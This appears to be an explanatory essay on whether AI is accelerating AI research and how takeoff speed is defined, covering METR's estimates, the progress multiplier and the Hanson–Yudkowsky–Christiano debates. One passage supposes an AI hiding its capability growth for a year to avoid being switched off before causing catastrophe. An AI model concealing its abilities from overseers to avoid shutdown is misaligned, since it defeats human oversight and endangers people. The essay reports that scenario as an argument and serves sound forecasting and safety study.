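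The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Researchers also need to distinguish a permanent speedup from a one-time jump. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one year a much larger model adds another 10. The score rises by 25 points that year, 1.67 times the usual rate, but it might rise by only 15 the next year.

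Claude Mythos Preview could have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation but thinks the internal models rule it out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also allowed METR to see that scores kept rising quickly after Mythos.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and subsequent growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises that figure to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The graph has so few models and such large error bars that it is hard to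 tell these possibilities apart.

The choice of baseline matters too. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

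AI might be helping researchers try more ideas. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

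nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 came with its first models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and nobody attributed it to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same advance arriving a year later.

This fits METR's view of late 2025 but not its view of October 2026. If Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI's methods, its progress should now hold steady or slow down. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, unless other obstacles prevent it. A few more models may therefore provide better evidence than further analysis of the existing ones.

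Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that readers can't check METR's reasons for the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

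METR could still publish its main conclusions, which Anthropic did not control, and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Forecasters use capability scores to infer how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. Their estimates are 33 times the length OpenAI's models managed on the company's own work, and 41 times the length Google's managed. This gap shows only that the forecasts start too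 high, and AI could still be accelerating rapidly. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is more relevant to acceleration.

### Observed acceleration is not the multiplier

METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, whereas the progress multiplier compares recent progress with what the company would achieve now without AI. The two measures differ whenever something besides AI has changed.

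For example, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Without AI, the rate would now be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

The answer is sensitive to both inputs:

| Observed acceleration | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the increase | If it caused 80% | If it caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
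| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

These calculations assume that AI did not speed up progress during the earlier period. If AI had already made progress 1.1 times as fast, it would have accounted for 0.09 of the earlier rate of 1. The present rate without AI would then be 1.11 instead of 1.2, and the multiplier would be 1.8.

The 1.67 also includes progress from growth in training compute, while the AI Futures Project's multiplier covers only software. If software and compute each contributed 0.5 to the earlier rate, and compute's contribution has not changed, then software now contributes 1.5 with AI's help and would contribute 0.7 without it. The software multiplier would then be about 2.1.

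The multiplier can also be higher than the observed acceleration. If new ideas become harder to find, a company might need AI's help just to maintain its old pace. If removing AI would halve that pace, the multiplier is 2, but the observed acceleration is 1.

The distinction helps to reconcile statements by Anthropic and METR that seem to conflict. Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). This claim is about the multiplier, so it could be true even if METR is right that progress has doubled, since the illustration gives a multiplier of 1.67.

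However, Anthropic was less sure in private. Its unpublished estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and it thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a companion review, METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The staff's reported speed-up of 12 measures a third quantity, which should be larger than the other two because researchers also need computing power. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the whole doubling and depends on a simple formula, while the poll measures how fast people feel they are working.

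### What companies could record

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed metrics for companies to track how much AI research they have automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. They argue that existing data come mostly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how useful AI is in practice.

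| Metric | What it would add | Effort for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | How much of a speed-up hiring could explain | Low |
| Distribution of computing power | Whether experiments, training or safety research are getting more of it | Low |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether the company is shifting its spending from staff to computing | Low |
| Tests of AI's research skills | Early evidence of which work AI could take over | Low |
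| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as capabilities teams | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Which parts of the job still need people | Moderate |
| Trials comparing people and AI | AI's effect on the work, without relying on self-reports | High |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether automation has moved beyond routine work | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | How much AI can do without asking a person | Moderate |
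| Attempts by AI to subvert controls | Whether greater automation is becoming dangerous | Moderate to high |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many of AI's mistakes people failed to catch | Highest |

The first few would have helped with the main question in METR's assessment. If Anthropic's headcount were public, outsiders could judge whether hiring could account for more than a fifth of the acceleration, though they would still need to know how skilled the new researchers were.

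Kwa estimates that the share of time now spent coding could be as low as 17% or as high as 83%. Records of how people spend their time would narrow that range. A share well above 17% would be further evidence against a strict bottleneck elsewhere in the job.

Capital's share of spending is easy to calculate but harder to interpret. It would rise if a company replaced researchers with AI, but also if chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model. Growth in spending on AI use shows how quickly researchers are adopting AI, but not how much more research they are getting done. For example, dprkay reads a graph from OpenAI as showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most each used at least $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier.

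Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes on more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. If progress speeds up while headcount and growth in computing power stay the same, AI becomes a more likely cause, though a new training method could still explain it.

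## Continuity, speed and locality as separate dimensions

People who expect a "slow" takeoff may be thinking of its speed, its continuity or its locality. Continuity is whether progress stays near its earlier trend or jumps above it. Locality is whether one project gets most of the gains or many projects share them. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't show whether AI will stay on its new trend or jump above it, or whether other companies are speeding up as much.

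Speed, continuity and locality don't imply one another. Chess programs improved slowly, taking about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in 2007 equal to just over five years of earlier progress. Programs that generate pictures of faces improved quickly but continuously. They went from crude black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones in late 2018, with each research team improving only a little on the one before.

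Locality can vary independently too. Suppose one company's AI improves threefold every year and its rivals' AI improves twofold. After five years the company is almost eight times ahead, although every company has stayed on trend. A jump can also be global, for example if a researcher publishes a new training method and every company adopts it within a month.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

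Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts measure a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. In an example from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, but a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

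AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more. The group examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity in at least one of them. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so discontinuities are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

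Whether a technology is ahead of trend can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they may not have been ahead in energy per dollar.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on how fast the technology was already improving. If the technology in the example had been gaining 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have equaled ten years of progress, and the discontinuity would have been only five years. AI improves so quickly that even a large jump may be only a small discontinuity. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview added about six months of progress in two months, a discontinuity of about four months.

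The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a model would have to beat the trend by 140 points, or ten years of progress at that rate, to produce a moderate discontinuity. The rise from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 was 37 points. A model could therefore make a much larger jump than any before it and still fall short of a threshold that works well for ships and bridges.

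The measure doesn't work when progress starts from zero. The first scooter of a new model raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts handles these cases separately. AGI would also be the first of its kind, but the researchers expect anything important about it to show up in broader measures that were already rising, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

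### Steep curves without gaps

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no gaps, however steep it is. Suppose AI's ability follows the formula

Ability = 100 / (1 + *e*<sup>−1000*t*</sup>)

where *t* is the time in years before or after the midpoint. This curve is perfectly continuous, but it rises from 1 to 99 in a little over three days. If earlier progress had been slow, it would be an enormous discontinuity by Grace's measure.

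By contrast, the record score on a benchmark changes only when a company releases a better model. Its graph is therefore a series of steps, which is mathematically discontinuous even if every model arrives exactly on trend.

AI Impacts points out that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it could look much like one to outsiders. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

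### Which trend to extrapolate

Whether progress is above trend depends on what the trend is assumed to be. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been growing hyperbolically, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on how AI Impacts measured its size. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while in the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date.

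The same choice of trend determines whether the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity. Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that world output doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed, and about every 15 years after industry took over. Extrapolating the 900-year doublings from 1800 gives 8% growth over the next century, while a simple hyperbolic trend that reaches infinity in 2004 gives nearly a doubling. An exact doubling by 1900 would have been 800 years ahead of the exponential trend and two years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

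*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits hyperbolic and exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, misses the data by 10% on average. A combination of three exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) misses by 1.7%.

That is some evidence for separate modes, but a curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits better, and the ancient data are poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the same history, doubted that people could learn much more about it from sophisticated statistics than from informal argument.

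*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* instead treats the last 10,000 years of growth as hyperbolic, so growth could accelerate dramatically without leaving its trend. On Hanson's view, the same acceleration would break from the present exponential trend, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions broke from earlier ones. Two people could therefore forecast the same future output and disagree about whether takeoff was continuous.

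### One project or the whole world

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was largely about locality. "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself until it is vastly more powerful.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

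The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also expected ideas to leak between competitors, which would keep any one of them from getting too far ahead.

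Yudkowsky agreed that leaks and shared standards would matter, but he put more weight on how quickly a project's output improves the project itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. His larger precedent was the first molecule that could copy itself, which had no competitors on Earth and from which all life evolved.

Engelbart's failure is fairly weak evidence about AI, because his tools only helped people think, whereas an AI that can do research could replace the researchers. The first self-replicating molecule is not a close precedent either, because it had no rivals, while an AI project would start out among capable people and other AIs.

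Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, explained that in the local scenario a small team must, within hours to months, become better at either innovating or stealing resources than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI teams. It isn't enough for machines to become much smarter than people, or for a world full of smart machines to grow much faster than today's.

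Progress so far looks closer to Hanson's view. If nostalgebraist is right, the advance that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 reached Anthropic about a year later. But in some forecasts the whole takeoff lasts only a year, so ideas that spread at that pace might not reach a rival in time.

### Why Hanson's "slow" takeoff is fast

Hanson expected extremely fast growth, though writers on takeoff often classify him as "slow" because he opposed Yudkowsky's scenario. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next economic transition resembled the last two, world output would soon take between a week and a month to double. Even if the change was as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Over the next two years, it might grow a million-fold, or about 20 doublings.

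*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains that factories can already double the stock of physical capital in weeks or months, but new machines are of little use without more workers. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the whole economy might double every month or so, even without an AI redesigning itself. Hanson thought the substitutes would most likely be software copies of human brains.

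Hanson's scenario might even be fast by Christiano's criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Suppose growth speeds up over three years from one doubling every 15 years to one every year. If the growth rate rises by the same percentage each month, output grows only about 1.6-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast. If the rate instead rises by the same amount each month, output grows about 2.4-fold in those four years, so takeoff is slow.

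### Five views on three dimensions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI self-improvement is a matter of degree. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which many specialised AI services do the work that others expect from one general system. The world as a whole already improves itself, because technology helps people build better technology. Self-improvement can range from everyone contributing to improving a system to a system improving only itself, with almost no outside help. AI research could move a long way towards automation without any system becoming that isolated.

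| View | Speed | Continuity | Locality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Hours to months | Sharp break with the past | One project overtakes the world | Hanson and Yudkowsky; durations from Hanson's 2017 post |
| Hanson | A few years of transition, then output doubles in weeks | Break with the present trend, as in earlier transitions | Spread across the economy | IEEE Spectrum; Hanson's 2017 post |
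| Christiano | Years | Smooth acceleration | Spread across the economy | Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* |
| Drexler | No fixed duration | Gradual improvement of many services | Spread across many systems | Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* |
| *AI 2027* | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Steep acceleration without a single jump | One leading company, with rivals not far behind | Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* |

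Some of these placements involve judgement. Christiano's criterion concerns world output, so it doesn't rule out one company earning most of the gains. A commenter on the LessWrong post about "slow" takeoff suggested that Christiano may also expect an explosive phase after AI has already transformed the economy.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows why a single label can't capture all three dimensions. Its takeoff is fast and fairly local, like a "hard" takeoff, but progress accelerates from one milestone to the next without a sudden jump. How local it is also depends on whether the unit is a company or a single AI system. The gains are local to a company, but thousands of AI copies there share the work, so no single system improves itself in isolation.

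### The case against "slow"

The main objection to calling a smooth takeoff "slow" is that it may lead to superintelligence sooner than a sharp takeoff would, because AI helps with research from early on. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes this argument.

Suppose reaching superintelligence requires ten years of research at the human pace. In the sharp scenario, AI gives no help for nine years and then does the last year's worth of work in a week. In the smooth scenario, research goes at the human pace in the first year, 1.5 times as fast in the second, and 2, 2.5 and 3 times as fast in the next three, so the ten years of research take five.

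| | Superintelligence arrives after | Takeoff lasts, from AI's first help |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 9 years and a week | 1 week |
| Smooth | 5 years | 4 years |

The smooth takeoff takes about 200 times as long but finishes four years earlier. One commenter objected that the smooth takeoff really is slower. A plane that leaves on Friday is faster than a car that leaves on Monday, even if the car arrives first. One reply was that people discussing timelines almost always ask how soon AI will come, so they hear "fast" as "soon". The commenter accepted this but had also worried that people were confused about the ideas themselves, which new words wouldn't fix.

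A smooth takeoff also doesn't have to finish sooner. The post's writer held only weakly that it would, and another commenter pointed out that small improvements might not help much until late in the process. If AI made research only 1.1 times as fast after the first year, the ten years of work would take about 9.2 years, slightly longer than in the sharp scenario.

The writer preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Commenters proposed many alternatives, but they were often naming different things:

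| Proposed words | What they distinguish |
|---|---|
| Smooth or sharp; continuous or discontinuous | Continuity |
| Long or short | Speed |
| Concentrated or distributed | Locality |
| External or internal | Whether AI improves through the wider economy or through a closed process of self-improvement |
| Economic or atomic | Whether AI transforms the economy before it can do something physically drastic, such as releasing a super-virus |

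Most of these terms have drawbacks. "Long takeoff" sounds too much like "long timelines". "Smooth" may sound pleasant, and one commenter thought it wrongly suggested ordinary people would have time to understand what was happening and stay in control. A smooth takeoff could also be unpredictable, because a series of small innovations can arrive at a very uneven rate.

Using numbers avoids some of these problems. One commenter suggested estimating three intervals: from now until AI is transformative, from then until it is fully human-level, and from then until it is superintelligent. In 2024 this commenter expected intervals of about 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, while a researcher friend expected something closer to 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend expected superintelligence to take more than twice as long to arrive, but the final step to take only about five weeks. Calling one forecast "fast" and the other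 "slow" would hide that difference. The numbers are comparable only if both people define the milestones the same way.

### Speed relative to people

A commenter on the post suggested that speed relative to people, rather than to the calendar, could be a fourth dimension, and thought this was close to what Hanson had in mind in 2008.

Two takeoffs can be equally fast by the calendar but leave AI much further ahead of people in one than in the other. Suppose people and AI start out equally capable, and AI's ability doubles every six months, so that after three years it is 64 times as high. If people's own ability doubles only once a decade, AI is by then 52 times as capable as they are. If AI helps people so much that their ability doubles every eight months, AI is only 2.8 times as capable.

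The size of individual jumps in AI capability matters more when people can nearly keep up with progress. They might cope with AI that improves steadily and very quickly, but not with a model that is suddenly far beyond anything they have learned to use. If people can't keep up at all, even smooth progress will look abrupt to them.

The commenter doubted that people would keep up, because an advanced AI's way of thinking might be too alien for them to learn from. People might also produce far more with AI's help without understanding its work any better. For example, researchers could use AI to produce code 20 times as fast as before and still be no better at noticing its mistakes. A measure of human-relative speed would therefore have to specify which human ability it measures.

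## Disagreements that come from different definitions

People who agree about every event in a takeoff can still disagree about how fast it was. Suppose the next five years go like this:

| Year | Growth in world output | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Less than 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 2 | 4% | 20% of cognitive tasks, from the start of the year |
| 3 | 6% | All coding, from the start of the year |
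| 4 | 15% | Every cognitive task at human level from the start of the year; superintelligence from the middle |
| 5 | 120% | Superintelligence |

Three companies build this AI and stay within two months of each other. Their models improve along a trend that gradually gets steeper, and no model jumps above it.

### One future under six definitions

| Definition | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
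| Bostrom's bands | Six months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano's output criterion | Output grows 1.31-fold in the four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Start of year 2 to start of year 4 | Two years |
| Automated coding to superintelligence | Start of year 3 to middle of year 4 | 18 months |
| Continuity | No model is above trend | Continuous |
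| Locality | Rivals are at most two months behind | Not local |

The figure of 1.31 is 1.03 × 1.04 × 1.06 × 1.15. The two-year figure uses Davidson's measure from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Bostrom's result assumes that the superintelligence of year 4 far exceeds humanity's combined ability. If it is only much better than the best individuals, takeoff by his definition isn't over yet. The table omits the AI research progress multiplier because it depends on how quickly the companies would have progressed without AI's help, which the example doesn't specify.

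Small changes to the story can reverse some of these results. Suppose companies put the same AI to use sooner, and output grows by 3%, 12%, 30%, 50% and 120% in successive years. Output then grows 2.25-fold in the first four years, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion.

The same delay can make takeoff shorter by one measure and longer by another. If AI masters the last cognitive task five months later but superintelligence still arrives on the same date, takeoff shrinks from six months to one by Bostrom's definition and grows from 24 months to 29 by Davidson's.

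### The 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay about takeoff speeds, and the two then argued about it online. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky is willing to argue that world output won't double in four years before it doubles in one, provided that an AI consuming and transforming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of world output. The question on which he and Christiano seem to disagree therefore depends partly on what counts as world output.

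Without the condition, his forecast is neither slow nor fast under the criterion. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, so output in the ordinary sense would never double in a year. The best-known "fast" view therefore counts as fast only if economic output includes what an AI makes for its own purposes.

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons were also unrelated to how smoothly AI would improve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* separates two "fundamental" disagreements from two "contingent" ones, which are about regulation and deception.

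Yudkowsky argued that designing a vaccine already took only a day, while getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect economic growth. He expected that the company that ended the world would have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that regulators would have needed a few more years to approve it.

Deception can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an AI's IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200, and it would need 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is, its best strategy is to hide its progress for a year. People would see little change during that year, and then a catastrophe.

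Someone who accepted only these two arguments could expect a fast takeoff by the output criterion even if AI improved as smoothly as Christiano predicted. Christiano noticed this during the conversation. His main update was that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a model that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world.

The fundamental disagreements are about whether AI progress is discontinuous and what happens when AI improves AI. Christiano thought that if the system that ended the world could improve itself overwhelmingly in a day, a system from years earlier could have done the same in a month and would have taken off first.

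Yudkowsky replied that a design can have nearly all the right ingredients and very little of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact on the world. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the reaction will have died out after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but will have grown to about 22 million neutrons if each is 1.001 times the size.

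The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a smooth change in design will have smooth effects. It's less clear that AI research has a similar threshold, because human researchers already sustain progress without AI. Christiano expected AI to overtake people at AI research when it was roughly as fast as they were. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, and not when doubling still took a year.

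Measuring AI progress might have helped, but when Christiano asked whether one could measure how quickly researchers were improving their systems, Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and wondered what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the computation needed for a given task was falling. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be cool to measure, but he didn't think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

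They also tried and failed to find a bet. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky thought he might bet against any forecast that specific, but neither of them would have been surprised if Codex had failed to make money. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end of the world, and he proposed betting on that. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, though his view didn't rule it out, and he wanted to exclude recoveries from a pandemic. The bet was also awkward because Yudkowsky could win it only when the world ended.

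### Whether today's AI counts as evidence

Christiano later argued that AI revenue could provide earlier evidence. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. The fast view implies less revenue before takeoff, but no particular amount. Christiano supposed that, on the fast view, revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely.

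There are six such steps, and revenue of $1 billion rules out two of them. Under the fast view, revenue therefore had a two-thirds chance of getting that far, while under the slow view it was almost certain to. Reaching $1 billion thus multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by 3/2. The factor is 2.2 at $20 billion, roughly the leading companies' combined revenue in December 2025, and 3 at $100 billion.

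A critic objected that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't imply anything about the revenue of current AI, because language models are not even an early form of AGI. Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that lesser systems won't transform the world first. If lesser systems do transform the world first, he would call that a slow takeoff, whether or not they count as AGI.

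Christiano's reply seems right under the output criterion, which applies to growth from any source. But the critic was forecasting how quickly a particular kind of AI would improve once someone invented it. Revenue from language models is much weaker evidence about that, and it could keep growing for years without showing whether the forecast was right.

The size of the update also depends on the range Christiano chose. A believer in fast takeoff who had always expected AI to earn at least $100 billion before takeoff would have no reason to change their mind when earnings reached $20 billion.

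### Kokotajlo's two probabilities

Kokotajlo once gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff, then explained that he meant "fast" in the intuitive sense. He thought the chance was about 85% by the output criterion. Together, these figures imply a chance of at least about 15% that takeoff is fast by the output criterion but not in the intuitive sense.

Yudkowsky gave a 70% probability to the more extreme kind of takeoff he imagined, and Christiano gave it only 10–20%, so they were about 55 percentage points apart. One comparison made the gap look like 40 points because it listed Yudkowsky's 70% next to Christiano's 30%, which was for the output criterion.

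Kokotajlo's higher figure reflected how many conditions must hold for a takeoff to count as slow by the output criterion. A commenter explaining Yudkowsky's view had listed several, including that developers must build AI that can double the economy, it must not lead to superintelligence within four years, people must use it for a wide range of purposes, and regulators must let them. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%.

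A slow takeoff can be unlikely without a fast one being likely, since output might never double in a year. Another person, guessing at Yudkowsky's position, allowed for this by putting 5% on a slow takeoff, 80% on a fast one and 15% on something else.

Kokotajlo later argued that short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely by the output criterion. By the same reasoning, someone who is confident that takeoff will be slow, and who sees only ordinary growth today, should conclude that superintelligence is still years away. Kokotajlo suspected that Christiano reasoned this way. Both arguments rely on a four-year doubling taking four years, but they reach opposite conclusions because the first starts from confidence in short timelines and the second from confidence in a slow takeoff.

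Christiano's timelines are now much shorter. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output doubles over the following year. For takeoff to be slow, output would already have to have doubled over the four years to November 2027. It grew by about 3% a year in the first three of those years, so it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth, which is very unlikely. The person best known for predicting a slow takeoff therefore now gives a substantial chance to a future that would be fast by his own criterion, unless the economy takes years to respond to superintelligence.

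### Four questions instead of one

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post from a project that modelled arguments about AI risk, divides the debate over takeoff speed into four questions. It asks them about "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI systems that can, alone or together, do almost all economically relevant information work or quickly learn to do it. The post summarises three writers' views and adds those of a generic sceptic:

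| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve AI faster and faster, until progress is almost vertical? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will capability jump around this level for some other reason? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow once the technology is mature? | Faster and faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Faster and faster, with complete doublings on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years, or more slowly |
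| Will many projects have comparably powerful AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" or "fast", but both expect an intelligence explosion. Hanson, who is often labelled "slow" along with Christiano, doesn't expect one. He and the sceptic give the same answers to three of the four questions but differ enormously on growth. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while one that doubles every five years grows by 15%.

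If two people give the same four answers and still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast, they probably disagree only about what "fast" means. Different answers usually point to a disagreement about what will happen. In the invented future, capability never jumps and three companies have similar AI, as Christiano would expect. But output doesn't go through a complete doubling before its growth becomes explosive, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Both could reasonably claim that events supported them.

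The four answers aren't independent. If capability jumps, one project will probably make the jump first, so people who disagree about jumps will tend to disagree about concentration too. An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily put one project ahead, because progress could speed up equally everywhere.

Some of the questions are also ambiguous because the post treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity. Its notes describe a case where they diverge. Suppose a larger language model predicts text with 99.9% accuracy instead of 99%, as the trend implied, but can now plan a year ahead instead of a day. It could run a company, while the smaller model could do little more than write news articles. Its usefulness has jumped even though its accuracy stayed on trend. Two people who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether capability had jumped,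 because one might define it by accuracy and the other by usefulness.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page with a similar table, defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. A sudden advance shared by every company would not count. According to the table, Kokotajlo and Christiano agree that the world will change significantly before AI reaches a critical level, that there will be an intelligence explosion, and that there won't be a discontinuity. They differ only on whether one project could get massively ahead. The table simplifies Kokotajlo's view, because he has several scenarios in mind, but it suggests that he and Christiano agreed about much more than their probabilities of a "fast" takeoff would imply.

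### What remains in dispute

People who agree on terms still disagree about AI progress. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) identifies three claims that many people in AI safety now accept: AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third might expect the first four years of the invented future but not the fifth.

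The clearest recent example of a factual disagreement is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected, but Erdil said their main difference was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power stays fixed and the supply of data that AI didn't generate stays roughly fixed, but AI keeps finding better ways to use both. This feedback loop continues long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months.

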